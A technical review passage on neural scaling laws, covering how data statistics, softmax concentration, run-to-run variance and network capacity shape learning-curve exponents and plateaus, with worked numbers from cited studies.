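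Two further experiments support the broader idea that the inputs set the exponent β. Merging CIFAR-100's 100 categories into fewer, broader ones changed the error but had no visible effect on β. Adding random noise to the pixels of CIFAR-10 changed β strongly. The exponent also depended on the network, rising with width up to a point and changing only mildly with depth.

Text is harder to describe this way. Barkeshli and colleagues note that sequences of discrete tokens have no obvious smooth surface on which to measure distances.

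### The same result from a kernel

A second derivation reaches the same conclusion without measuring distances. When a very wide network trains with small steps, its weights barely change, and it behaves like a linear model with fixed features. A kernel is a function that gives the similarity of any two inputs under such a model.

A kernel has a list of patterns over the inputs, called eigenfunctions. Each has a strength, called its eigenvalue, and the model learns stronger patterns from fewer examples. Suppose the eigenvalues, sorted from largest to smallest, follow a power law, so that the i-th eigenvalue is i^(−(1+r)) for some positive r.

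Roughly, n examples are enough to learn the n strongest patterns. The loss is then proportional to the sum of the remaining eigenvalues (the tail of the spectrum), which is about n^(−r)/r. With r = 0.5, this sum is 0.2 at 100 examples and 0.02 at 10,000. The learning curve therefore has exponent β = r. Bahri and colleagues also derived this exponent without assuming that n examples are enough to learn n patterns, using a method from statistical physics.

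The intrinsic dimension d affects β through the number of patterns. On a simple d-dimensional surface the patterns are waves, and the number of different waves with a frequency of up to f grows as f^d, so the i-th wave in order of frequency has a frequency of about i^(1/d). A smooth kernel gives high-frequency waves small eigenvalues. If the kernel can be differentiated t times, the eigenvalues must fall at least as fast as f^(−(d+t)), which equals i^(−(1+t/d)). When they fall no faster than that, r = t/d, and β is again inversely proportional to d.

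Bahri and colleagues checked this with random-feature models on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The eigenvalues closely followed a power law, and the exponents of the learning curves tracked those of the eigenvalues. But the labels came from a linear teacher that used all the features with random weights, whereas real labels may depend on some patterns much more than on others. The derivation also assumes fixed features. Networks that learn their own features do better, and Bahri and colleagues found that trained features gave noticeably steeper curves than random ones.

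### Rare items

Hutter's model has no geometry at all. Its learner sees items drawn at random, such as words, and stores each one with its label. It gives the right label whenever a stored item comes up again and errs on every item it has not seen. If item i comes up with probability pᵢ, the expected error after n draws is

E(n) = sum over all items of pᵢ·(1 − pᵢ)^n

The factor (1 − pᵢ)^n is the chance that item i never came up during training, and pᵢ is the chance that it comes up in the test.

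The shape of the curve depends on how common the rare items are. If there are m equally likely items, the error falls exponentially, as e^(−n/m). Many natural collections instead follow Zipf's law, in which frequency is a power of rank. Suppose pᵢ is proportional to i^(−(1+α)) for some positive α. An item comes up about n·pᵢ times in n draws, so the learner has probably seen the items with pᵢ above 1/n. These are the items up to a rank of about n^(1/(1+α)). The combined probability of all the items beyond rank R is proportional to R^(−α). Substituting the first expression for R gives an error proportional to n^(−β), with

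β = α/(1 + α)

For α = 1, let item i have probability 1/(i·(i+1)), which is close to 1/i² for large i. The three most common items then account for 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12 of all draws. After 10,000 draws, item 100 has come up about once on average. The items beyond it have a combined probability of 1/101, or about 1%, which is a rough estimate of the error. Hutter's more accurate calculation gives an error of 0.886·n^(−0.5), or 0.89% at n = 10,000.

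With α = 0.1, rare items make up much more of the total, and β is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.091. Halving the error then takes 2¹¹, or 2,048, times as much data.

| Draws n | Error when α = 1 (β = 0.5) | Error when α = 0.1 (β = 0.091) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.9% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 0.89% | 51% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.089% | 34% |

Hutter also tested real text, the first 20,469 words of a book. More than half of the different words appeared only once. Word frequency in typical text is roughly proportional to 1/rank, which puts α near zero, where the formula for β stops being useful. A power law still described the learning curve reasonably well at moderate n. At larger n the error fell faster than the fitted power law because the sample had a limited number of different words.

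If item frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/n. Within this model, an exponent well below 1 therefore suggests a long tail of rare items. Noisy labels add a floor and a 1/n term to the error but don't change the Zipf exponent.

The learner cannot generalise between similar items, which is the main thing neural networks do. Hutter called the model totally unrealistic for deep learning and did not know whether the formula for β holds outside it.

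Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, apply the same reasoning to "patterns", meaning separate pieces of structure that a network could learn. They assume that pattern frequencies follow Zipf's law and that a network learns the more common patterns first. At any moment, a frontier separates the mostly learned patterns from the mostly unlearned ones, and the loss above the floor is the combined frequency of the unlearned patterns. Their data exponent is the same as Hutter's, although they write it as (α − 1)/α because their α is larger by one.

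Their version allows for patterns that a network learns only after several examples. If it needs 10 examples of each pattern instead of one, it needs 10 times as much data to reach any given error, but the exponent stays the same. Architectures and training methods could therefore differ greatly in how many examples of each pattern they need without changing the slope, which would fit the parallel curves that Hestness and colleagues found for competing designs. Choosing training data so that rare patterns carry less of the total weight would make the curve steeper.

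Zou and colleagues also apply the frontier to network size and computation. A network with N weights can hold only a limited number of patterns, and a short training run learns only some of them. The loss is roughly the largest of three terms, one each for data, size and computation. A learning curve shows the data exponent only while the data term is the largest.

Nobody has a list of the patterns in language or images, so researchers cannot count their frequencies directly. They can obtain any β between 0 and 1 by choosing the Zipf exponent after the fact. A stronger test would be to measure something in the data first and then predict the slope.

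### Predicting the exponent from text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) attempted such a test in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They argue that theories based on fixed kernels offer limited guidance for language models, which learn their features during training. In their account, a model trained on little data can learn only how a token depends on the last few tokens before it, and more data lets it use tokens from further back.

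The calculation uses two measurable properties of a text. One is the conditional entropy, the average loss of a perfect predictor that sees only the previous t tokens. It falls as t grows, because more context makes the next token easier to guess. The theory assumes that it approaches its limit as t^(−γ). The other is the correlation between tokens t positions apart, meaning how much the presence of one changes the chance of the other. It weakens with distance as t^(−b). (The paper calls this exponent β.)

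The prediction then follows in three steps:

1. Estimating correlations from n tokens of text leaves a random error of about 1/√n. A correlation becomes detectable once it exceeds that error.
2. Setting t^(−b) equal to n^(−1/2) gives the longest usable distance, which is about n^(1/(2b)).
3. If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its loss above the floor is proportional to the distance raised to the power −γ. The loss therefore falls as n^(−γ/(2b)).

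Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ and b on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Text | Entropy exponent γ | Correlation exponent b | Predicted learning-curve exponent γ/(2b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

On TinyStories, training on ten times as many tokens lets a model use context 3.7 times as long, which removes about 35% of the loss above the floor.

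Measuring the correlations only required counting pairs of tokens. The conditional entropy was harder to measure because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length, so most contexts never repeat. Cagnetta and colleagues instead used the losses of trained language models, which cannot be lower than the conditional entropy and approach it as n grows. Several model designs gave consistent values of γ, including one that looks up matching passages and is not a neural network. This makes it more likely that γ is a property of the text.

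The prediction was tested on models trained from scratch for each value of n, in a range where neither network size nor computation limited the result. The loss fell at close to the predicted rate on both datasets. The fitted slope matched the prediction within the margin of error across all eight points on WikiText, and across at most ten of the first twelve on TinyStories.

They also measured the loss at each context length t. These curves differed considerably because predicting from a longer context takes more data to learn. When they rescaled the curves by the measured exponents, with no further fitting, the curves fell onto a single line. This is stronger evidence for the theory than the match in slope, because the predicted shift has to be the right size at every t. One exception was a LLaMA-style model trained on TinyStories, whose curves lined up better with a b between 0.6 and 0.7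 than with the measured 0.88.

The theory assumes that the model quickly learns to use the tokens within its reach. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this for contexts of up to 12 tokens and found that the remaining loss at those lengths fell faster than the overall curve. They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods.

In these experiments the usable distance reached only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Large commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at once. It is unknown whether the two statistics keep following the same power laws over such distances. On WikiText, the correlations already changed slope at about 32 tokens.

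### One exponent for all language models

A separate line of work derives the exponent from how networks produce probabilities. Language models use a function called softmax to turn a list of scores into probabilities. The larger the difference between two scores, the more the probability concentrates on the higher one, so to predict a next word with near certainty, a model must score it far above the others.

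Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* that this requirement alone can slow training to a power law. They found that a network learns fairly early which option should score highest, then spends most of its training making the scores larger. Suppose the overall size of the scores is s and the best option leads the runner-up by 0.1s. Softmax then gives the best option 52.5% of the probability the two share at s = 1, 73% at s = 10, and 99.995% at s = 100.

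Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, trace the exponent to such close calls. At score size s, the network's output is still uncertain on inputs where the lead is smaller than about 1/s. If the data contain close calls of every size, down to exact ties, the share of uncertain inputs is proportional to 1/s, and so is the loss. Training increases s at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, which scales as 1/s², so s³ grows in proportion to training time. The loss therefore falls as time^(−1/3).

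"Time" here means the sum of the learning rates over all training steps. For a model that passes over its text once, this sum is roughly proportional to n, so β is one third and halving the gap between the loss and its floor takes 8 times as much text. The only properties of the data that the derivation uses are that correct predictions are concentrated on a few options and that close calls exist.

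This result comes from a toy model, a single layer that chooses among 128 classes. Lee and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.341 in the same kind of model. Liu and colleagues obtained the same one-third slope after adding layers, after giving the inputs a power-law structure, and on handwritten digits. When the correct answers were spread evenly over many options, the loss fell much faster, roughly exponentially.

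They then evaluated Pythia, a family of open language models with published copies from throughout training. After they subtracted a fitted floor, the loss of models of very different sizes fell along nearly the same line, with exponents close to one third. The scores the models gave to possible next tokens grew at first, as the theory requires, but later stopped growing while the loss kept falling at the same rate.

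The study of attention offers an explanation for that mismatch. Attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that decide how much each earlier token should influence the current prediction, also use softmax. In toy models with two softmax functions, the loss fell with an exponent of one third whenever at least one of them had to learn concentrated probabilities. In Pythia's largest model, some attention heads' scores were still growing as the cube root of time late in training. Liu and colleagues also trained a small model without softmax at its output. The output scores soon stopped growing, but the scores in some attention heads kept growing, and the later part of the loss curve still had an exponent of about one third.

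*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) generalizes these results into the hypothesis that current language models belong to one "universality class", a term from physics for systems that differ in detail but share the same exponents. If so, generic mechanisms would fix the exponent at one third, and changes in the data or the architecture would alter only the coefficients. In the formula E(n) = c + a·n^(−β), better data would lower a or c but leave β unchanged.

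Under the hypothesis, the part of the loss due to limited width is also inversely proportional to width, and the part due to limited depth is inversely proportional to depth. The Pythia models support these two claims less firmly than the claim about training time, because they span a limited range of sizes. Other model families fit the width and depth claims better. Liu and Gore describe the work as a position paper and say that the hypothesis needs further verification.

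### Where the two accounts disagree

If Cagnetta and colleagues are right, the text determines the slope. Halving the loss above the floor would then take about 42 times as much data on TinyStories and 137 times as much on WikiText. Under the universality hypothesis, it would take 8 times as much on both, at least once the models' predictions are concentrated enough.

The measured exponents for language vary widely, and much of the variation depends on whether researchers included a floor in the fit. OpenAI's 2020 scaling study left it out and found 0.095, which Liu and colleagues consider too low for that reason.

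| Measurement | Exponent | Floor in the fit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2020 study | 0.095 | No |
| WikiText, Cagnetta and colleagues' prediction | 0.141 | No |
| TinyStories, Cagnetta and colleagues' prediction | 0.185 | No |
| Chinchilla, original fit | 0.28 | Yes |
| Chinchilla, later fit to reconstructed data | 0.37 | Yes |
| Pythia, against training time | 0.31 to 0.37 | Yes |
| Two-layer Transformers on web text, Barkeshli and colleagues | 0.51 | Yes |

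The missing floor is also Liu and colleagues' main objection to the work on TinyStories and WikiText. Its effect could be large. Because a floor flattens the log-log plot, a true exponent of one third would look like 0.185 if the floor made up 45% of the loss, and like 0.141 if it made up 58%. The predicted and measured slopes could still agree, because leaving out the floor also makes the measured γ too small, so both slopes would be too low.

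The two predictions are also too close together to show that the slope depends on the text. They differ by 0.044 with a combined standard error of about 0.028, and a difference of 1.6 standard errors could easily be chance.

The evidence for a fixed exponent also has weaknesses. Most of it comes from language models in which n and training time grow together, so it cannot separate the effect of more data from that of longer training. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap between Chinchilla's exponent of 0.28 and one third to learning rates that varied between runs, which means the exponent for n can differ from the exponent for time. When Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla data separately for each network size, the exponents mostly ranged from 0.3 to 0.6.

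Barkeshli and colleagues trained small Transformers on random walks, in which a walker moves between 8,000 points along randomly chosen connections and the model predicts the next point. Neither the walks nor the network of connections contained any power law, but the learning curves still followed a power law with a floor. The squared error of this fit was at least 50 times smaller than that of an exponential curve. This contradicts the view that power laws in learning curves must come from power laws in the data.

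But the exponent was about 0.75 for the random walks, 0.55 for artificial text in which each token depended only on the one before, and 0.51 for real web text, all above one third. This variation with the data is hard to reconcile with a single fixed exponent, although the models were small and the hypothesis may not apply to the random walks. The random walks also show that training can make the curve less steep. The Transformers approached the floor more slowly than the 1/n rate of a program that simply counted how often the walker made each move.

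Liu and Gore suggest that both accounts may be right at different stages. Early in training, a model's predictions are spread over many options, softmax has little effect, and the structure of the data sets the slope. Later, the predictions become concentrated and the exponent rises to one third. Longer curves for TinyStories and WikiText, fitted with a floor, could test this. The two slopes should converge near one third if the suggestion is right, and remain different if the text determines them.

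Training on the same text more than once would distinguish the two accounts more directly. Liu and Gore argue that, once a dataset is large and varied enough, further progress may depend on the number of training steps rather than the amount of new text. A second pass over the same text should then lower the loss almost as much as fresh text would, at least until the model begins to memorise. If Cagnetta and colleagues are right, a second pass should help much less, because the random error in the correlations depends on the amount of distinct text, which repetition does not increase.

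## Why do results vary less as the training set grows?

Two groups that train the same kind of network on n examples from the same source will usually measure slightly different test errors. The gap tends to shrink as n grows, but some remains at any n. The size of the gap matters because a drop between two points on a learning curve means little if repeated runs differ by more than the drop.

Results vary between groups for three reasons. Each group draws its own training examples, and some draws are more useful than others. Each group also uses its own random starting weights and order of examples. Finally, each group tests on a limited number of held-out examples, which gives only an estimate of the network's true error rate. More training data reduces the variation from the draw of examples. It has much less effect on the variation from starting weights and order, and it reduces test-set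 noise only by lowering the error rate.

### Noise from the test set

If a network has a true error rate e and the test set contains T random examples, counting its mistakes is like counting heads in T tosses of a biased coin. The standard error of the measured rate is √(e(1 − e)/T). With 10,000 test examples, it is 0.40 percentage points at 20% error, 0.22 points at 5% and 0.10 points at 1%. So as more training data lowers the error, the rate measured on a test set of the same size varies less.

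In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) varied one source of randomness at a time, with 200 runs for each. Redrawing the data caused the most variance. Changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much, and changing the order of the examples had about the same effect. But each redraw changed the test examples as well as the training examples. On three classification tasks, the variance from redrawing was close to what the coin-toss formula predicts, which suggests that most of it came from the test set.

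Researchers who measure learning curves usually use the same test set for every run, so the binomial formula overstates the scatter between runs. Suppose every network gets the same 90% of the test images right and has an even chance on each of the rest. The average error is 5%, but only the results on the uncertain 10% can differ from run to run. On 10,000 images, the standard deviation between runs is 0.16 percentage points, while the formula gives 0.22.

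In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) measured this scatter by training 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 with identical settings and different random seeds. Their average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Jordan then split the test set in half to check whether the lucky seeds had produced better networks. The quarter of runs that scored best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

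The networks made mistakes on different images, and whether a network got one image right was almost independent of whether it got another right. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two outcomes were independent, 22.0% of the networks would get both right, and 21.8% did. Full independence across all images would give test error a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points between runs, and the measured value was 0.149. From this small difference, Jordan estimated that the networks' true error rates had a standard deviation of 0.033 points, so about 95% of the variance between runs was test-set noise.

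Some kinds of training produce real differences between runs. Networks trained for only 4 passes through the data instead of 64 had true error rates with a standard deviation of 0.52 points. For BERT-Large, a language model that Jordan adapted to a small task 1,000 times, the standard deviation was 2.08 points. Networks trained on ordinary photographs also differed much more when Jordan tested them on sketches (0.257 points) than on photographs (0.034 points).

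### A formula for the scatter between runs

Hoiem and colleagues describe the variance of the measured error at training-set size n as

σ²(n) = σ₀² + s²/n

The term s²/n is the variance that comes from choosing the training examples at random. Suppose that swapping one example for another shifts the test error by about s/n, because each example is only one of n. Then n independent shifts of that size have a combined variance of n·(s/n)² = s²/n, so doubling the training set halves this variance.

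The term σ₀² comes from the random starting weights and randomness during training, such as the order of the examples. More data does not remove it, because a deep network can reach many different solutions that fit the training examples about equally well. By contrast, a linear model with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, which training reaches from any starting point. When Jordan trained such a model repeatedly, the standard deviation between runs was below 0.01 points. Initialisation variance can also keep a deep network's average error high enough to cause a plateau.

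Hoiem and colleagues had few runs to check the formula with. For each CIFAR-100 curve they trained 16 networks on 25 images per category, 8 on 50, 4 on 100, 2 on 200 and 1 on 400, with no overlap between training sets of the same size. A variance estimated from four runs is typically off by about 70%, and a single run gives no estimate at all. They therefore averaged the estimates over many network designs and found that the formula fitted well with σ₀² = 0.2, which makes σ₀ about 0.45 percentage points of error. They kept that value fixed and estimated only s² for each curve.

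Suppose the variance is s²/n plus a constant 0.2, where s² = 40 and n is the number of images per category. The standard deviation is then 1.34 points at 25 images and 0.55 points at 400, and it never falls below 0.45. The two terms are equal at 200 images.

The value of σ₀² is uncertain. In their guide for users, Hoiem and colleagues recommend 0.01, which makes σ₀ only 0.1 points, and note that the fitted curve is not very sensitive to the choice. Their σ₀² may also include test-set noise. They tested every CIFAR-100 network on the same 10,000 images, and by the coin-toss formula this noise could have a variance of up to 0.16 at 20% error. Their data therefore support a term that stays roughly constant as n grows, but much of it may be test-set noise rather than real differences between networks.

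### Why a fixed network approaches its limit as 1/n

The random draw of training examples also raises the average test loss. Bahri and colleagues use this to predict how a network of fixed size approaches its floor. The argument is easiest to follow for a network with a single weight:

1. For any given value of the weight, the training loss is an average over n examples. It differs from the loss on unlimited data by a random amount whose variance is proportional to 1/n. If the penalties on single examples have a standard deviation of 1, the difference is typically 0.1 at n = 100 and 0.01 at n = 10,000.
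2. If training responds smoothly to the training loss, it ends at a weight that differs by a small random amount δ from the one that unlimited data would give. The typical size of δ is proportional to 1/√n. Positive and negative values nearly cancel, so the average of δ over many draws is only of order 1/n.
3. Near the unlimited-data solution, the test loss is approximately L∞ + g·δ + ½h·δ². Here L∞ is the test loss with unlimited data, and g and h are the slope and curvature of the test loss at that point. The averages of δ and δ² are both of order 1/n, so the expected test loss is L∞ + A/n for some constant A.

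This is a power law with a floor and β = 1. Bahri and colleagues call it variance-limited scaling.

The same expansion gives the s²/n term. The term g·δ cancels when averaged over many runs, but not in a single run. Its standard deviation between runs is proportional to 1/√n, so its variance is proportional to 1/n. If the unlimited-data solution minimises the test loss, g is zero and the variance falls faster than 1/n. This holds for any fixed set of starting weights, but different starting weights can lead to different values of L∞. That variation does not depend on n, so it belongs in σ₀².

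Bahri and colleagues tested the prediction on networks with roughly 1,000 weights and far more training examples than weights. They used the whole training set at every step and averaged over 20 draws for each point. The exponents were close to 1 for fully connected and convolutional networks, on several image datasets and two kinds of loss. They did not prove the result for training in small batches, though they expect it to hold if settings such as the batch size stay fixed as n grows.

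Many practical networks are far from this regime. Hoiem and colleagues' full CIFAR-100 training set had 40,000 images, while their ResNet-18, a common image classifier, had 11.7 million weights. Bahri and colleagues expect networks with more weights than examples to follow the smaller exponents that depend on the data.

### Scatter compared with the remaining error

The scatter between runs can shrink in absolute terms and still grow relative to the remaining error. Hutter showed this with a learner that memorises items and errs on every item it has not seen. In each run, at a given training set size, the learner predicts one next item and is either right or wrong. If its expected error is μ, the standard deviation of that outcome is √(μ(1 − μ)), or about √μ when μ is small. At μ = 0.01 the standard deviation is about 0.1, ten times the expected error.

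Averaging k runs divides the standard deviation by √k, so a clear curve needs many more than 1/μ runs, where μ is the expected error. In Hutter's example with β = 0.5, estimating μ with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 1,000 runs at 100 draws and 11,000 at 10,000 draws.

Real experiments are less extreme because each run is tested on thousands of examples instead of one. But the noise still grows relative to the error as the error falls. With 10,000 test examples, the standard error is 2% of the measured value at 20% error, 4.4% at 5% and 10% at 1%. Reducing the standard error to 2% of the measured value at 1% error would take about 250,000 test examples.

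Hutter also considered the learner's average error over all its predictions so far. This average falls with the same exponent as the current error, and its variation between runs shrinks faster than its mean, so one run is enough to estimate it for large n. The average includes the larger errors from early in the run, which makes it twice as high as the current error when β = 0.5.

For a curve with a floor, the useful comparison is between the scatter and the error above the floor. The table continues the illustration with σ₀² = 0.2 and s² = 40. The error above the floor is assumed to be 20 points at 25 images per category and to fall with β = 0.3.

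| Images per category | Standard deviation between runs (points) | Error above the floor (points) | Scatter as a share of that error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.34 | 20.0 | 6.7% |
| 100 | 0.77 | 13.2 | 5.9% |
| 400 | 0.55 | 8.7 | 6.3% |
| 1,600 | 0.47 | 5.7 | 8.3% |
| 6,400 | 0.45 | 3.8 | 12.0% |

When the number of training examples n is small, most of the variation in test error comes from which examples happen to be drawn. As n grows, the standard deviation falls roughly as n^(−0.5). This is faster than the error above the floor falls, so the curve becomes less noisy. When n is large, the standard deviation levels off near a value σ₀ and hardly changes, while the error above the floor keeps shrinking.

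### How many repeats, and what error bars show

If independent runs have standard deviation σ, the average of k runs has a standard error of σ/√k. A researcher who does k runs at each size and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm can conclude that doubling the data helped only if the average error drops by more than 1.645·√(2σ²/k).

With σ = 0.45 and β = 0.3, doubling the training set lowers test error by 0.94 points when the network is 5 points above its floor, and two runs at each size bring the threshold below that gain. At 1 point above the floor, the gain is 0.19 points, and bringing the threshold below it takes 31 runs at each size. Even with 31 runs, the experiment would detect the gain only about half the time, because the observed drop is as likely to fall short of the true gain as to exceed it. The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the gain, so single runs are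 least informative where the curve is nearly flat.

These calculations assume that the repeats are independent. Bouthillier and colleagues give a formula for repeats that share something, such as a single search for good settings. If V is the variance of one run and ρ is the correlation between runs, the average of k runs has variance

V/k + ρ·V·(k − 1)/k

With ρ = 0.5, the average of a hundred runs has a variance of 0.505V, slightly worse than the 0.5V of two independent runs. In experiments by Bouthillier and colleagues, repeating the training with only new starting weights gave, at best, about the precision of two fully independent repeats. Also changing the data split, data order and other random choices gave much better precision without adding computation per run, so they recommend varying as many sources of randomness as possible.

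An error bar reflects only the sources of variation that changed between runs. If runs differ only in their seed, it misses the variation from the choice of training examples, and if they share a test set, it misses the variation from the choice of test examples. Overlapping training sets also make error bars too short. For a simple average, if each subset contains a fraction f of the available data, the variance between subsets is only (1 − f) times the variance between fresh samples of the same size, so subsets of half the data show half the variance. Error bars can therefore narrow towards the right-hand end of a learning curve partly because larger subsets overlap more.

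### Differences between language models

*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports that the standard error of language models' measured loss also fell as the models and training sets grew. But variation between seeds depends on the training settings too. In five repeats of a model with 50 million weights, each trained on 6 billion tokens, this variation was up to three times larger with high learning rates or small batches.

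The difference in loss between two single runs can still be as large as the improvement from more data. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the training losses of two runs differed by 0.011 on average when only the starting weights changed, and by 0.016 when only the data order changed. By comparison, if the gap between the loss and its floor shrinks as a power law with exponent β = 1/3, doubling the training text lowers the loss by about 0.010 when it is 0.05 above its floor.

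Scores on benchmarks (sets of test questions) can vary much more than loss. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) compares models with 1.3 billion weights trained with different random seeds. After 100 billion training tokens, their accuracy on many benchmarks still varied greatly, even when the data order was the same, while the loss-based measure was fairly stable. A benchmark score from one run is therefore a poor way to locate a plateau, even when the loss varies little between runs.

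Models with nearly equal losses can also make different predictions. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, combined the models' predictions by averaging their log-probabilities. They measured the disagreement, or spread, as the average loss of the individual models minus the loss of the combined prediction. The spread is zero when the models agree completely.

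One study compared 72 pairings of public models, including models that differed only in their seeds and models from different generations. It also trained small models that predict text one character at a time. Disagreement between models fell as a power of the number of weights, with exponents of about 0.08 to 0.20. The loss that remained after combining the models fell faster. In one public family, making the models 100 times larger would reduce disagreement to 47% of its starting value and the remaining loss above the floor (the loss that no model could remove) to 33%. Disagreement therefore makes up a growing share of the removable loss, even as it shrinks. The size of this share depends on an uncertain estimate of the floor, but the exponents for disagreement do not.

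In the character-level models, adding data without enlarging the model changed the spread little between 25 and 200 bytes of training text per weight. This agrees with the idea that some differences between networks remain however much data is used, although Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured disagreement in predictions rather than spread in test loss. Varying the data order as well as the starting weights increased the spread by only about 4%.

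Much of the disagreement between models depends on early training. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues copied a partly trained model and trained each copy on the remaining text in a different order, the copies disagreed much less than independently trained models. By their fitted formula, sharing the first half of training removes about 63% of the spread, and sharing only the first 2.5% removes about 17%.

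*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) followed models with different seeds through training. Their predictions first became more alike, then diverged sharply, then began to converge again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smaller ones never did. Predictions for common words and grammatical words such as "the" agreed sooner and more reliably than those for rare words. A model may therefore need to reach a certain size before more training makes its predictions independent of the seed.

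## Which plateaus come from the network and its training?

A learning curve flattens when the error above its floor is small compared with the floor. Part of the floor can come from the data, for instance from wrong labels, and no change to the network will remove that part. The rest comes from the network and its training, and engineers can lower it without better data by changing the network's size, design or training settings, or by averaging the predictions of several networks.

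### Networks that are too small

A network with few weights can represent only a limited range of functions. When the training set is small, most of the network's error comes from having too few examples to identify the best of these functions, so adding examples reduces the error. Eventually the examples determine the best function almost exactly, and adding more barely reduces the error.

Hestness and colleagues trained one speech recognition design, Deep Speech 2, at several sizes on growing shares of 11,940 hours of recorded speech. The network with 1.7 million weights stopped improving at about 170 hours, and the one with 6 million weights stopped at about 860 hours. A network with 87 million weights stayed close to the trend of the best networks up to larger training sets.

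Of the two smaller networks, the larger had 3.5 times as many weights and plateaued at about five times as much data. If the plateau point grew only in proportion to the number of weights, scaling up from the 6-million-weight network would put the largest network's plateau at about 12,500 hours, slightly more than the whole collection. This is a rough estimate from two measured points, but it is consistent with the largest network improving for longer.

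The learning curves of the two fixed-size translation networks, with 17 and 48 million weights, flattened more gradually. A power law with a floor fit both curves with a relative error below 0.6%. Theory from the early 1990s had predicted this shape, with the floor equal to the error of a network that has used up its capacity.

A larger network removes this kind of plateau, and as the Baidu composite curves showed, it need not grow as fast as the data.

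*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) measures how a capacity floor depends on width, the number of neurons in a layer. It uses a toy model in which all information passes through a narrow layer of K neurons. For values of K from 32 to 512, the loss stopped falling at a value proportional to K^(−1.3), so doubling the width cut the final loss by about 59%.

### Tasks that compete for the same neurons

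A capacity plateau can affect some of the tasks a network is learning without affecting the rest. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied this with a mixture of 32 artificial prediction tasks, some much more common than others. Each network had one shared layer of N neurons, followed by a separate output layer for each task. The networks could learn any one of the tasks but had difficulty learning all of them from the mixture.

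The answer to each task depends on one or more features of the input. Huang and colleagues proved that the loss is lowest when the network's N neurons represent the N features with the highest utility. A feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by the feature's strength in that task. The features left out determine how low the loss can go.

Suppose there are 32 tasks, each with a single feature of equal strength, and the frequency of task k is proportional to 1/k². A layer of 8 neurons then learns the 8 most common tasks. The other 24 make up 5.4% of examples, and the network does no better on them than always predicting the average answer. With 16 neurons, the unlearned tasks make up 1.8% of examples, and with 32 neurons the network learns every task. When Huang and colleagues trained networks of 1 to 64 neurons in this setting, the tasks each network learned matched the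 prediction almost perfectly.

They also checked whether the narrow networks were just learning slowly, using a version with several features per task. They trained networks with 8 to 256 neurons for a million steps, ten times their usual length, on about a thousand fresh examples per step, or about a billion in total. Tasks that fitted within a network's capacity reached a loss near zero by 100,000 steps. The others stayed near the loss of always predicting the average, with no downward bend in their curves over the remaining 900,000 steps.

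Training itself keeps the network from learning rare tasks, because examples of common tasks undo progress on them. For a single neuron and two tasks, let θ be the angle between the neuron's direction and the direction that suits the common task. An example of the rare task increases θ a little, and each example of the common task then shrinks it by a fraction of about 2η, where η is the learning rate. After G common examples, about e^(−2ηG) of the rare task's progress remains. With η = 0.001, 82% remains after 100 common examples, but only 14% remains after 1,000.

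A wider network avoids this cycle because it has enough capacity to learn the common tasks almost completely. Its error on them is then too low to cause large weight changes, so training on them no longer undoes what the network learned from the rare examples.

Huang and colleagues tested this by withholding a rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplying many of its examples at once, keeping the total number the same. Longer gaps made networks learn less of the task, especially narrow ones. The same amount of data can therefore produce a plateau or steady progress, depending on how the examples are spaced.

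They repeated the study with OLMo, an open language model, in five sizes from 4 million to 4 billion weights, trained on up to 210 billion tokens. They inserted artificial tasks into ordinary web text. In one task, 100 random tokens stood for the numbers 0 to 99, and the model had to predict whether the first of two numbers was smaller than the second.

When the task appeared at least once in every 420,000 tokens or so, models of all sizes had about the same loss on the task at any given loss on ordinary text. Size only affected how quickly both losses fell. When the task appeared once in about 4 million tokens, the smaller models departed from this relationship one after another, and their loss on the task levelled off at different values. Such a plateau would barely show in the average loss over all text, because the task made up so little of the text.

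The weight changes also fitted the explanation. In the neurons that handled the task, changes caused by ordinary text pushed the 20-million-weight model along or against the task's direction almost at random. In the billion-weight model, these changes were nearly independent of that direction.

Huang and colleagues trained their language models for about 50,000 steps, so their results cannot show that the plateaus are permanent. The results suggest two remedies, widening the network or raising the share of the rare task in the training data, and the second may be cheaper.

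### Functions outside the network's reach

Some plateaus persist even in infinitely wide networks. *Learning curves of Gaussian process regression with power-law priors and targets* (Jin, Banerjee and Montúfar, 2022) proved this for Gaussian process regression. This method starts with a probability distribution over functions, updates it with the training examples and predicts with the average of the updated distribution. Under certain conditions, an infinitely wide network makes the same predictions.

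The method can only build functions from its kernel's eigenfunctions. Jin and colleagues split the function to be learned into a part that can be built from these eigenfunctions and a part that can't, and call the size of the second part μ₀. The squared error above the noise falls as a power of n if μ₀ is zero, and otherwise converges to μ₀².

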